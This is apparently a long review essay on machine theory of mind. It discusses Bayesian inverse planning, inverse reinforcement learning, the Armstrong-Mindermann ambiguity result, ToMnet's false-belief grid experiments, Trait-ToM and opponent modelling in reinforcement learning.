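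The high score for desires also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from telling apart seven broad types of animation, such as "checks the far spot and returns". Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires barely correlated with people's ratings (0.07). People hardly distinguished between scenes of the same type when they rated desires, so there was little variation for the model to predict. They did distinguish between such scenes when they rated beliefs, and there the correlation was 0.28.

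The 2011 paper had reported similar results, with correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. These fell to 0.61 and 0.39 in a version of the model where the student never updated his beliefs. The first experiment in the 2017 paper looks like a new analysis of the 2011 data, so its results probably don't count as a replication. Both papers describe the same 78 scenarios and the same numbers of men and women, including one man whose answers the researchers discarded.

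Cuzzolin and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that going directly from observations to mental states gives less accurate predictions. It did for desires and for the carts, but not for beliefs. The cue-based model was also a simple weighted sum, so its failures are weak evidence about what a deep network could do. The models were predicting what onlookers would say about a cartoon student, who had no real preferences to check the answers against.

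Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people might agree with the model and both be wrong. People probably plan well when looking for lunch, but onlookers may also assume people are rational when they aren't, which would explain why experiments on irrational choice seem so surprising. In five of the 78 scenarios, the student took a route that made no sense whatever the student believed or wanted. These five accounted for most of the model's largest errors in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

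### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers had been working on a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer works out a reward function from behaviour, as one of the Sigma agents did. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) describes a widely used version in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This applies the same softmax rule to a whole path instead of a single action.

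Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argues that the two problems are essentially one. Beliefs correspond to an agent's model of the world and desires to its reward function, and a planner combines them into a policy. An observer can use this model to predict what somebody will do, or work backwards from their actions to infer what they think or want. The argument rests partly on the match with human judgments in simple displays like the food trucks, and partly on the range of other uses for the idea. Robots have used it to predict where pedestrians are heading, and to choose paths that reveal their own destination early. A similar account works for language. If someone says "the big cat" rather than "the cat", a listener can infer that the speaker knows of two cats, because otherwise the extra word would be wasted effort.

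The correspondence is looser than the title suggests. Jara-Ettinger concedes that researchers disagree on what a reward function stands for, treating it variously as a goal, a desire or an intention. Langley and colleagues note that most inverse reinforcement learning methods also assume that the person being observed has a roughly correct picture of the world. Such a method would go wrong on the Sally-Anne test. If Sally goes to the basket while her marble is in the box, the method, assuming she knows where it is, must conclude that she doesn't want it. Bayesian theory of mind avoids this mistake by inferring beliefs and desires together.

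The model's beliefs are still unlike the ones people attribute to each other. It assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, which is easy with three trucks and two parking spots but infeasible in a city. When Sally sips from a coffee cup and spits out leftover wine, an onlooker infers that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that the observer should start by assuming that others share its beliefs, then look only for the differences that matter. This resembles the default that Leslie proposed for young children.

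Desires have structure as well. Someone may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or want coffee only after eating, and a single number for each state of the world does not show where such preferences come from. Inference also takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every combination of beliefs and desires it considers. Neural networks such as ToMnet can do without explicit planning but need a great many examples. Jara-Ettinger proposes combining the two, with a network making a quick first guess and a planner refining it.

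### Many minds fit the same behaviour

All these methods more or less assume that the planner is known. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer does not know how rational the person is and so has to infer the planner too.

They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, which contains everything the person wants. The planner p contains all the person's rationality, mistakes and biases, and turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if it produces exactly that policy. Suppose that a student who can choose between the Mexican and the Korean truck always eats at the Mexican one. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

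- Mexican food is worth 1 and Korean food 0, and he picks whatever is worth most.
- Both are worth 0, and he goes to the Mexican truck regardless of what they are worth.
- Mexican food is worth −1 and Korean food 0, and he picks whatever is worth least.

Watching him eat more lunches will not help, because all three pairs predict the same lunches. The general result is just as easy to prove. For any policy and any reward function, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy connects the two.

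When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Each of the three pairs above can be built from the policy with only a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

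In its general form, the first pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does at each moment, so every slip counts as a success. If the student walks to the truck on a day when it is closed, this pair implies that he wanted to stand in front of a closed truck. A sensible account would say that he wanted lunch and forgot the day, but it would also have to specify how often he forgets things and in what way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes the sensible pair more complex than the silly ones. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

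They call this last step a conjecture and support it with arguments instead of a proof. People in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a sensible account contains choices that the behaviour alone does not settle. However, one damaging part of the result does not depend on the conjecture. Given any sensible pair, an observer can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best. The behaviour stays the same and the program hardly gets longer, so the observer cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name.

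### Does the theorem count against pure learning?

Cuzzolin and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a system cannot acquire theory of mind by learning alone, even with more data or a more powerful network. They are right that more data would not help, but the theorem is about recovering preferences. It puts no limit on prediction, and Armstrong and Mindermann begin by assuming that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly. A car needs only a correct prediction to avoid an accident near the ice cream van. If it could predict children's behaviour that well, it would slow down there whichever pair it had inferred.

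The ambiguity matters when a machine acts on someone's wishes. A robot fetching the student's lunch should bring Mexican food according to the first pair, anything according to the second, and Korean food according to the third. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine pursuing the reward it has inferred may fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The ambiguity also affects explanation, which Cuzzolin and colleagues count among the advantages of theory of mind. The three pairs explain the same lunch in incompatible ways.

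No real observer sees a complete policy, so representing desires may still help an observer predict what people do in new situations, such as when a hedge hides the ice cream van from the children. Researchers can measure whether it does, which the theorem leaves open.

The theorem also applies to systems other than neural networks. If a designer builds a system with one component for desires and another for planning, and adjusts both until the predictions match the behaviour, the system can still settle on any of the three pairs. Bayesian theory of mind avoids this problem because its designers fixed the planner in advance. Under the softmax rule with a positive β, better options are always more likely, which rules out the possibility that the student seeks out the worst lunch. This assumption is reasonable for a short walk to a food truck. It works less well when people repeat the same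 mistake, because the rule treats errors as random and the model will therefore interpret a regular mistake as a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something or making a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them. People judge one another's wishes and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Wu and colleagues' work shows how much such choices can affect the result. They used PsychSim to simulate two players in a search-and-rescue task and tried to recover each player's rewards from the team's behaviour. Their method needs a predefined set of profiles for what each player might think the other wants. With profiles close to the players' real goals, it recovered rewards similar to the true ones, but when the set included profiles with opposite goals, it failed to converge.

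The theorem is therefore a better argument for choosing assumptions carefully than for using one kind of architecture. A designer can build the assumptions into a model's structure or give them to a learning system as a starting point, but they need justification either way.

### Later replies

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in silly ways, for example with a single "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still look for laws. The comparison is fair, but a physicist can accept any division that predicts well, while a machine meant to serve people needs the right one. A more serious problem is that people may have nothing in their heads that corresponds to a single reward function. In that case there would be no correct pair to find, and the observer would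 need some other description of what people want.

Most researchers have responded by adding assumptions. Langley and colleagues, including three of the four people who had used the theorem against pure learning, reviewed several such attempts in 2022. Shah and colleagues proposed learning a person's biases as part of the planner, then looking for the reward that would produce the observed behaviour given those biases. The system still needs a way to separate biases from wishes, so the theorem still holds. Armstrong and Mindermann describe as a promising first try an early method that starts from a planner with random errors and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) mentions versions of inverse planning for people who don't always make the best plans.

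Reddy and colleagues built a system that infers a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. It watches the person perform several tasks whose rewards it already knows, so it can attribute any odd behaviour to those beliefs. It then uses what it has learned about them to infer what the person wants in a new task. The known rewards provide information that, according to the theorem, observation alone cannot. This approach seems practical when an experimenter can set the tasks, but much harder when observing strangers in the street.

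Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. Different procedures produce the same call in the two cases, so someone who could read Alice's procedure could tell which it was. They would still need to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which is difficult with a brain.

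Langley and colleagues suggest that machines might take the missing assumptions from neuroscience or learn them from data about human cognition. Text may be another source, since people constantly describe what others want and what mistakes they make. A system that learns from these descriptions has to assume that they are mostly right. Some recent versions of inverse planning rely on language models, including *AutoToM* (2025) and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). In the second, a language model writes 20 hypotheses about a man choosing between restaurants and revises their probabilities as he walks.

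## Can a neural network learn about other minds from behaviour alone?

Inverse planning requires someone to write the planner and decide how rational people are. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid both in *Machine Theory of Mind*. Their neural network, ToMnet, learns to predict what simple artificial agents will do from the way they move around a grid. It has no built-in assumption that agents have goals, avoid needless steps or may see only part of the grid. If its predictions come to reflect these things, it must have learned them from the agents' behaviour.

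ToMnet learns only from the errors in its predictions. It takes no actions in the grid and earns no rewards, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent. Some of the agents it watches, however, had learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning. Others acted at random or followed a planning algorithm.

### Learning to learn about strangers

ToMnet uses meta-learning, or learning to learn, because a network that had learned to predict one agent would have to start again with the next. Each training example is a small learning problem in which ToMnet receives recordings of an unfamiliar agent in a few grids, then has to predict what the same agent does in a new one. The next example involves a different agent. Over millions of examples, the network can reduce its errors only by learning to infer more about each agent from those few recordings.

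The network's weights hold what the agents in training had in common, which Rabinowitz and colleagues call a general theory of mind. Its embeddings, computed afresh for each agent, hold what distinguishes that agent from the rest, which they call an agent-specific theory of mind. In terms of Bayes' rule, the weights act as the prior and the embeddings represent the estimate after some evidence. Because the weights stay fixed after training, the network can model a new agent with one quick calculation, without the repeated planning that slows down inverse planning.

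### Three networks in one

ToMnet has three parts, which train together. The character net deals with the past. It turns each recorded episode τ, a list of what the grid looked like and what the agent did at each step, into a few numbers, then adds up the results:

e_char = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ)

Here f is the network and e_char is the character embedding, which has two or eight numbers depending on the experiment.

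The mental state net deals with the current episode, up to the step before the prediction:

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

This embedding is much larger. It has 32 numbers for each of the grid's 121 squares, which leaves room to record where the agent has been and what was there.

The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid, x, and gives a probability for each action a:

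π̂(a | x, e_char, e_mental)

The hat marks this as an estimate of the agent's policy. If ToMnet were applied to the student and the food trucks, the character net could infer from his earlier lunches that he likes Mexican food. The mental state net could encode that he has just walked past the Korean truck, and the prediction net would then predict that he will go round the building.

In most of the experiments the prediction net has two further outputs. One is the probability that the agent will consume each object, which it does by walking onto it. The other is a map of where the agent will spend its time, called the successor representation. The value for a square s is

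SR(s) = (1/Z) × Σ γᵏ × [1 if the agent is on s after k steps, otherwise 0]

where the sum runs over all future steps k and Z makes the whole map add up to 1. The number γ, which is below 1, gives the near future more weight. With γ = 0.5, each step counts half as much as the one before. ToMnet predicts separate maps for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

The error on an action is −log π̂(a), where a is the action that the agent took. The error is 0.69 if ToMnet gave that action a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. The other outputs have similar error scores, and all of them count equally in training.

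### Agents that act at random

The first agents had no beliefs or goals to infer. Each ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions (up, down, left, right and stay) with fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues created several species of these agents on 11 by 11 grids with randomly placed walls, and trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species. A number α set how erratic each species was. At α = 0.01, an agent might go left almost every time, while at α = 3, agents varied their actions far more.

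This problem is simple enough to have an exact answer. If an agent has taken a certain action n times out of N, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will do so next time as

(n + α) / (N + 5α)

Before any observation, each action has a probability of 20%. After a single move to the left, the probability of another left move is 96% (1.01/1.05) if α is 0.01, but only 25% (4/16) if α is 3. ToMnet's estimates came close to the exact probabilities, although nobody had given it the formula. A version trained on both species at once learned to allow for either kind of agent.

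Rabinowitz and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, because earlier theory suggests that a network trained this way will approximate Bayesian inference. The experiment also showed that a ToMnet trained on one species of agent made worse predictions about the others. If it is trained only on agents with rigid habits, it will treat a single step to the left as a habit, so its predictions about an erratic agent will usually be wrong.

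### Agents that want something

The next agents could see the whole grid, which now held four objects. Reaching any object ended the episode and earned a reward between 0 and 1. Each agent's rewards were concentrated almost entirely on one favourite object. Agents lost 0.01 for each step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. They calculated the best route with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, so they too had learned nothing.

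Given one complete episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet broadly predicted the agent's next step, the object it would choose and its route in a new grid. In a harder version, ToMnet was given only a single step from each of up to ten past grids, and its predictions improved with the number of steps. Even with no past steps, it did better than chance, because it had learned what any agent in this population would do, such as moving away from corners. When walls shut an agent in with a single object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take that object even if it preferred another. This is the agent's best choice, since every further step is penalised.

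Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for walking, 0.5 per step, so that these agents usually went to the nearest object. A short walk to a green object could then mean either that the agent likes green or that it dislikes walking, while a long detour to an orange object could only mean that it likes orange. ToMnet learned to make this distinction from single episodes. After seeing the detour, it predicted that the agent would head for orange from anywhere in the new grid, and after the short walk, it mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearest object. Bayesian theory of mind can make the same inference, but only because its designers included a penalty for walking in the model.

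ToMnet has no component reserved for an agent's reward function. But when Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted them, the agents grouped by favourite object, even when the network was trained only to predict the next step.

### Agents that learned for themselves

Only the third set of agents was trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent was a neural network trained for over 100 million steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal square and another 1 for then consuming its favourite object. The first of the three species was blind: it had a memory but perceived only its own last action and reward. The second saw the 5-by-5 block of squares around it but had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory.

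Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents (three species, four favourite objects and ten networks for each combination) and tested it on 120 new ones. Each set was less varied than 120 separately trained networks would be, because it came from only 30, all trained by the same method. The researchers got the four favourites by relabelling the objects that a trained network saw, so that a network that had learned to seek blue would seek pink.

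These agents' behaviour depended both on their character and on what had just happened to them, so both embeddings should help. To check, the researchers retrained ToMnet with parts removed. They also tested the full ToMnet with its character embeddings shuffled, so that each prediction used another agent's embedding. The table gives the errors on the new agents, where lower is better.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Map of future squares |
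|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| With both, characters shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

An error of 1.12 on the next action means that ToMnet typically gave the right action a probability of about 33%, and 0.73 means about 48%. No observer could reach 100%, because the agents themselves acted partly at random. ToMnet relied almost entirely on the character net to predict which object an agent would consume, as one would expect for a lasting preference, while the mental state net helped more with the next action. With shuffled characters, ToMnet did worse than it would have by giving all five actions equal probability, which would produce an error of 1.61. The full version's error on the next action was almost the same for the agents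 it had trained on (0.72), so it had not just memorised them.

ToMnet received no species labels for the agents, but its predictions still suited each species. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall and then turn, that agents without memory would take whatever object they came across, and that agents with both sight and memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

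Rabinowitz and colleagues could not at first interpret the eight numbers in the character embedding. They added a penalty for the information the embedding carried, which forces a network to keep only what is necessary. Two of the numbers then tracked the species, two tracked the favourite object, and the other four carried no information. The embeddings also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by keeping the wall on its right, and the other by keeping it on its left.

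### The Sally-Anne test on a grid

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave agents false beliefs by letting the grid change without the agents noticing. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 0.1 probability that the four other objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5 by 5 view, which extends two squares in each direction, could react if its favourite object moved within that range, but if the object moved further away, the agent kept heading for the old location until it discovered the change. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents, all with sight and memory, and tested it on 40 new ones.

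Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, match the grid test to the puppet play step by step. An agent that prefers blue sees the blue object, as Sally knows where she put her marble. It leaves to reach the subgoal, and the objects swap while it is away. The question is then whether it will go back to where the blue object used to be. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' test scenes, the subgoal lay at various distances from the blue object, and they measured how far a swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

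(p without swap − p with swap) / p without swap × 100%

The probability dropped sharply when the agent could see the swap and stayed the same when it couldn't. ToMnet predicted this pattern. Its input included the whole grid and every swap, so it had to keep its own information separate from the agent's.

Because these scenes were hand-made, Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in random mazes. ToMnet again predicted that agents would react much more to nearby swaps than to distant ones, but it did not learn exactly where an agent's view ends. It predicted that swaps outside an agent's view would have some effect on the agent's next step, when they had none. When ToMnet was trained on agents with different views, from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 squares, it also had to infer from each agent's past episodes how far that agent could see. It predicted that short-sighted agents would miss more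 swaps.

The agents were competent but imperfect. One of them, with a 5 by 5 view, barely changed its next step when its favourite object appeared right above it, and corrected itself only on the following move. An observer that assumed the agent acted rationally would expect it to go up immediately. A network that learns from what agents do can pick up this delay without anyone describing it.

### What happened without any swaps in training

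Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet on recordings of the same agents in grids where objects never swapped, so it had no examples of an object moving while an agent couldn't see it. When they tested it with swaps, its predictions still followed the same pattern, which they found the most surprising of their results.

A plausible explanation is that agents with a limited view reveal what they know through their behaviour, even when no objects move. An agent that has passed the blue object goes back to it, while one that has not seen it keeps searching, even if the object is just out of view. An observer that knows only where the objects are will confuse the two agents. To predict both, it must track what each has seen, which also lets it predict what an agent will do after an unseen swap. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a grasp of others' false beliefs can arise simply from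 watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and they give the architecture no special credit.

A sceptic could answer as Ruffman and Perner did about infants. The test in random mazes measures how much a swap changes the prediction, and a network that gave little weight to distant objects when predicting the next step would show the right pattern without representing what the agent believes. The longer-range predictions count against the simplest form of this explanation. ToMnet correctly predicted that unseen swaps would alter the agents' routes later, once the agents discovered them, and a network that ignored distant objects would not have predicted this. A more complicated rule about behaviour might still explain both findings.

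### Asking for the belief itself

So far ToMnet could predict what an agent would do but had no output for what the agent believed. To add one, Rabinowitz and colleagues first trained the agents to report their beliefs. For the subgoal and each of the four objects, an agent assigned a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the possibility that it was not in the grid. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone.

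The network predicted that a swap would change an agent's reported belief only if the agent could see it, though the boundary was again blurred. It also predicted that agents with a wider view would update their beliefs over a longer range. Its character embeddings separated blind agents and those with a 3 by 3 view from the rest, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 by 7 views from those with 9 by 9 views, because they behave so similarly.

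An agent's memory feeds two separate outputs, one for actions and one for reports, so the reports do not drive the agent's behaviour and could in principle differ from whatever does. ToMnet learned to predict where an agent would say the blue object is if asked, and the experimenter asks a child for roughly the same kind of prediction about Sally.

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this method will scale, for two reasons. First, ToMnet needed the agents' reports of their beliefs as training labels, and people don't continually report what they believe. The researchers suggest that an observer might instead learn from its own mental states, to which it has some access, or from the little that others reveal. Second, nobody can predict all of another's beliefs, so an observer would need a way to infer a particular belief when it matters. The model in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind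 Reasoning* (2026) avoids the first problem by inferring beliefs as hidden variables from behaviour, without belief labels. It often predicts actions at least as well as rival systems that use labels.

### Does it need too many examples?

Jara-Ettinger objected to the amount of training. The best neural network for inferring goals needed 32 million examples to match a six-month-old infant, and an infant learning the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day. Mao and colleagues repeat the calculation and name ToMnet as the network. The figure of 32 million fits the training schedule in the appendix of the 2018 paper, 2 million rounds of 16 examples each.

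That schedule doesn't show how much training the network needed. Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same 2 million rounds for every experiment except the one with random agents, which had 40,000, and they report that they picked sensible-looking settings without tuning them. ToMnet might have reached the same level with far fewer examples, but the paper doesn't show how many. The word "labelled" also makes the requirement sound harder to meet than it was. In the goal experiments, the label was what the agent did next, which any onlooker could see by continuing to watch. Only the belief predictions needed information from inside the agents.

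Jara-Ettinger expected meta-learning to reduce the need for data. ToMnet already uses meta-learning, but it reduces the data needed for each new agent, not the data needed for training. ToMnet can characterise a new agent from an episode or so because it has already been trained on millions of examples of how agents behave. Infants may get part of that general knowledge from evolution, in which case six months of experience is the wrong figure to compare with ToMnet's training data.

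The objection still matters for anyone who wants an observer of people. Software can generate millions of episodes of agents on a grid overnight, but it can't generate records of real human behaviour. The experiment with random agents also suggests that examples from the wrong population would be a poor substitute. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, point out that ToMnet learned only about artificial agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues left realistic three-dimensional scenes, observers with only a partial view, and a comparison with human judgments for future work.

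### Beliefs or patterns?

Shortly after ToMnet appeared, *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018) applied a simplified version of it to simulated racing cars, which have no beliefs. Given a sequence of throttle, brake and steering inputs and the movements that followed, the network had to predict how the car would move next. After training on 42 cars, it predicted the movements of 12 new ones with very small errors. One embedding, like the output of ToMnet's character net, described what a car is like in general, and another tracked its current state. Sport utility vehicles ended up with similar embeddings, probably because they are so heavy.

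The method works on anything with stable traits and a changing internal state, so good predictions and tidy embeddings alone are not evidence that a network represents minds. The evidence has to come from cases such as the swaps, in which an agent's behaviour depends on a false belief.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin argue that even those cases show little. Cuzzolin also led the 2020 paper that argued against pure learning. In a short study in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), they rebuilt ToMnet as a model called ToMnet-N. It predicts one action at a time, feeding each prediction into the next, instead of producing several kinds of output at once. A new map generator gives it more varied grids, and they removed the mental state net because they feared it encourages shortcuts. ToMnet-N predicted the agents' paths accurately, and they also ran it on a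 false-belief test. They attribute its success mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios, rather than to real inference about mental states.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin's paper contains no scores, so readers can't judge how well ToMnet-N did on false beliefs or how its results changed with the share of such scenarios. They cite the 2018 paper for the 10% share, but the corresponding number there is the 0.1 probability of a swap at the subgoal. The actual share of false beliefs in the original training was lower, because agents saw some swaps happen and some episodes ended before the agent reached the subgoal.

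The original control is a more serious problem for their explanation, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got the same pattern after reducing the share of swaps in training to zero. ToMnet was therefore not repeating what it had learned from false-belief examples. However, the agents had practised in grids with swaps, even though their recordings contained none. Habits they had formed because of swaps, such as checking on an object again, may still have shown in the recordings. The researchers also describe the match as qualitative.

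Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin may nevertheless be right about ToMnet-N. They describe the mental state net as the part that handles historical trajectories, but in the original design the character net processed past episodes and the mental state net processed the current one, from which an observer could learn what the agent has and hasn't seen. A model without a mental state net may depend more on ready-made patterns, unless its step-by-step predictor serves the same function. Retraining ToMnet-N without any false-belief scenarios would largely settle the question.

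Any such test would also need a baseline. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a way to train agents for teamwork in the cooking game Overcooked, and includes a Sally-Anne test with eight cupboards. The agent scored 0.74 before the training and 0.88 after it, so most of its final score cannot be credited to the training.

"Pattern recognition" and "real inference" may not exclude each other, since a network that tracks what an agent has seen does so by recognising patterns. A more useful question is whether something inside the network stands for the agent's belief and affects the prediction accordingly. Shuffling ToMnet's embeddings made its predictions worse, which shows that the embeddings matter but not what they stand for. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* goes further and reports that changing the beliefs its model had inferred systematically changed the model's predictions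 of actions.

### Traits that rewire the prediction net

In ToMnet, the character embedding is just one more input to the prediction net. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, gave character a larger role. People often explain what somebody does by their traits, and the same situation leads a careful person and a reckless one to different actions. In their model, Trait-ToM, an agent's past behaviour determines some of the weights of the prediction net itself:

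h = σ(W₁ × features + b₁)

output = W₂ × h + b₂

The features combine the current scene with the mental state embedding, and σ is a simple non-linear function. In Trait-ToM, a second network calculates W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ from the character embedding, whereas in an ordinary network they are fixed after training. Trait-ToM therefore has a different version of the prediction net for each agent, and that version changes as the observer processes more of the agent's behaviour.

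The agents in this study had to fetch a key and take it to the door in their preferred colour. There were 32 types, which differed in colour, in how far they could see and in how they searched. Some wandered at random, while others guessed where an object was, went to look and guessed again. All were belief-desire-intention agents with hand-written rules. During training, the observer also received each agent's current intention (to find something, go somewhere or pick something up), so it did not learn from behaviour alone.

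Nguyen and colleagues trained both models on a mixture of all types and also on one type at a time, which is closer to how an observer might meet people. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the intentions of the agents that search by guessing, when the observer could see the whole scene.

| Order of training | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| All types mixed | 75.9% | 82.1% |
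| Guessing agents first, then random ones | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| Random agents first, then guessing ones | 46.6% | 54.6% |

Trait-ToM did better in every row with slightly fewer weights. Its lead grew only in the last row and shrank in the middle row to about the size of the variation between training runs, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it grows when agents arrive one type at a time. The order of training made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Both models lost more than 20 percentage points when they were not trained on all the types together, which is a serious drawback for an observer that has to keep learning.

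In a version of the Sally-Anne test, the doors swapped places after the agent had seen the one it wanted. Nguyen and colleagues compared how much the swap changed each agent's later route with how much the models predicted it would. The correlation was 0.936 for Trait-ToM and 0.929 for ToMnet when agents had the narrowest view, and 0.864 and 0.850 when they had the widest. The differences between the models are statistically significant but tiny, and ToMnet, the older model, had already learned most of what this test measures.

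The gap between the two models was easier to see when an assistant acted on their predictions. Nguyen and colleagues built an assistant that could see the whole scene and step in when an agent was heading for a door that was no longer there. Each intervention carried a penalty, so the assistant had to learn when help was worthwhile. Agents succeeded more often with help based on either model's predictions than on their own. A reinforcement-learning assistant using Trait-ToM's predictions achieved more successes in less time, and with fewer interventions, than one using the other model's.

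Rabinowitz and colleagues had named putting the observer inside an agent that has to act among others as an important next step. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network inspired by ToMnet that predicts a partner's intentions in Overcooked, again with intention labels from the game. *ToMCAT* (2025) places a ToMnet in each member of a team and adds a profile of the observer itself as an input. The original ToMnet did not need this profile because it observed from outside and its predictions could not affect the agents, whereas teammates respond to what the observer does.

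## Does reward teach an agent to model the agents around it?

ToMnet observes other agents without interacting with them. An agent that plays or works among others earns reward for its own actions, so it will learn to predict the others only if doing so helps it act better. Whether it helps depends first on how much the others change.

The simplest approach treats other agents as part of the environment. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out when this works. Let s be the state of the game, a the agent's own action, and π_o(o | s) the probability that the opponent responds with action o. The probability of reaching a new state s′ is then

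T(s, a, s′) = Σ π_o(o | s) × T(s, a, o, s′)

where the sum runs over everything the opponent might do. If π_o never changes, T doesn't either, and the agent faces an ordinary learning problem. This explains why the Sigma negotiator gained so little from modelling an opponent with fixed habits.

If the opponent is also learning, π_o changes and T changes with it, so the agent's old estimates go out of date. The agent can relearn them, but only slowly, because its only evidence is that its actions no longer lead where they used to. Hidden goals cause trouble even if nobody is learning. Suppose a partner wants red coins in half the games and blue coins in the other half. Averaged over many games, π_o describes a partner with a mild interest in both colours, which doesn't match the partner in any single game.

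### A separate network for the opponent

He et al. gave their agent two networks. One takes the state of the game as input, as in ordinary deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the Q value of each action. The other, the opponent network, condenses statistics about how the opponent has been playing into an embedding.

They tried two ways of combining the networks. In the simpler version, the final layers receive both summaries and calculate the Q values from them. The other version has several "experts", each of which estimates Q values from the state alone, while the opponent network decides how much each expert counts:

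Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a)

The weights w add up to 1. If one expert has specialised in attackers and another in defenders, an agent that is probably facing an attacker might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The opponents are unlabelled, and the errors in the Q values train all the parts together, so an expert specialises only if doing so improves the estimates.

The first test was a one-against-one football game on a 6 by 9 grid. The opponent followed hand-written rules and chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The table gives average rewards, where 1 would mean winning every game.

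| Agent | Against attackers | Against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained only against attackers | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Ordinary network, trained only against defenders | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary network, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| With opponent network, summaries joined | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| With opponent network, experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The ordinary network did worse against attackers when it was trained against both modes, and the opponent network avoided most of this loss. However, an agent gains little in this game by telling the modes apart. If both are equally common, the agent trained only against attackers averages 0.69, slightly more than either version with an opponent network (0.68), and an agent that always knew the mode could reach only 0.70. The opponent network's advantage over the ordinary network (0.65) may come partly from steadier training,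 which He and colleagues also observed.

The second test was quiz bowl, a contest in which players hear a question word by word and the first to buzz may answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. A separate network guessed the answer, so the agent only had to decide when to buzz. It played against recordings of people who had played online. The opponent network received each person's average buzzing point, error rate and number of questions answered.

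The opponent mattered more here. The average reward was 0.95 for the ordinary network, 1.04 for the version with the summaries joined and 1.29 for the version with experts. Against the slowest players, who heard at least three quarters of the question before buzzing, the ordinary network lost 1.01 points on average because it kept buzzing too early, while the two versions with an opponent network gained 0.81 and 0.56. In one example, the version with experts usually buzzed just before its opponent, but waited for more clues if the opponent had already answered wrongly.

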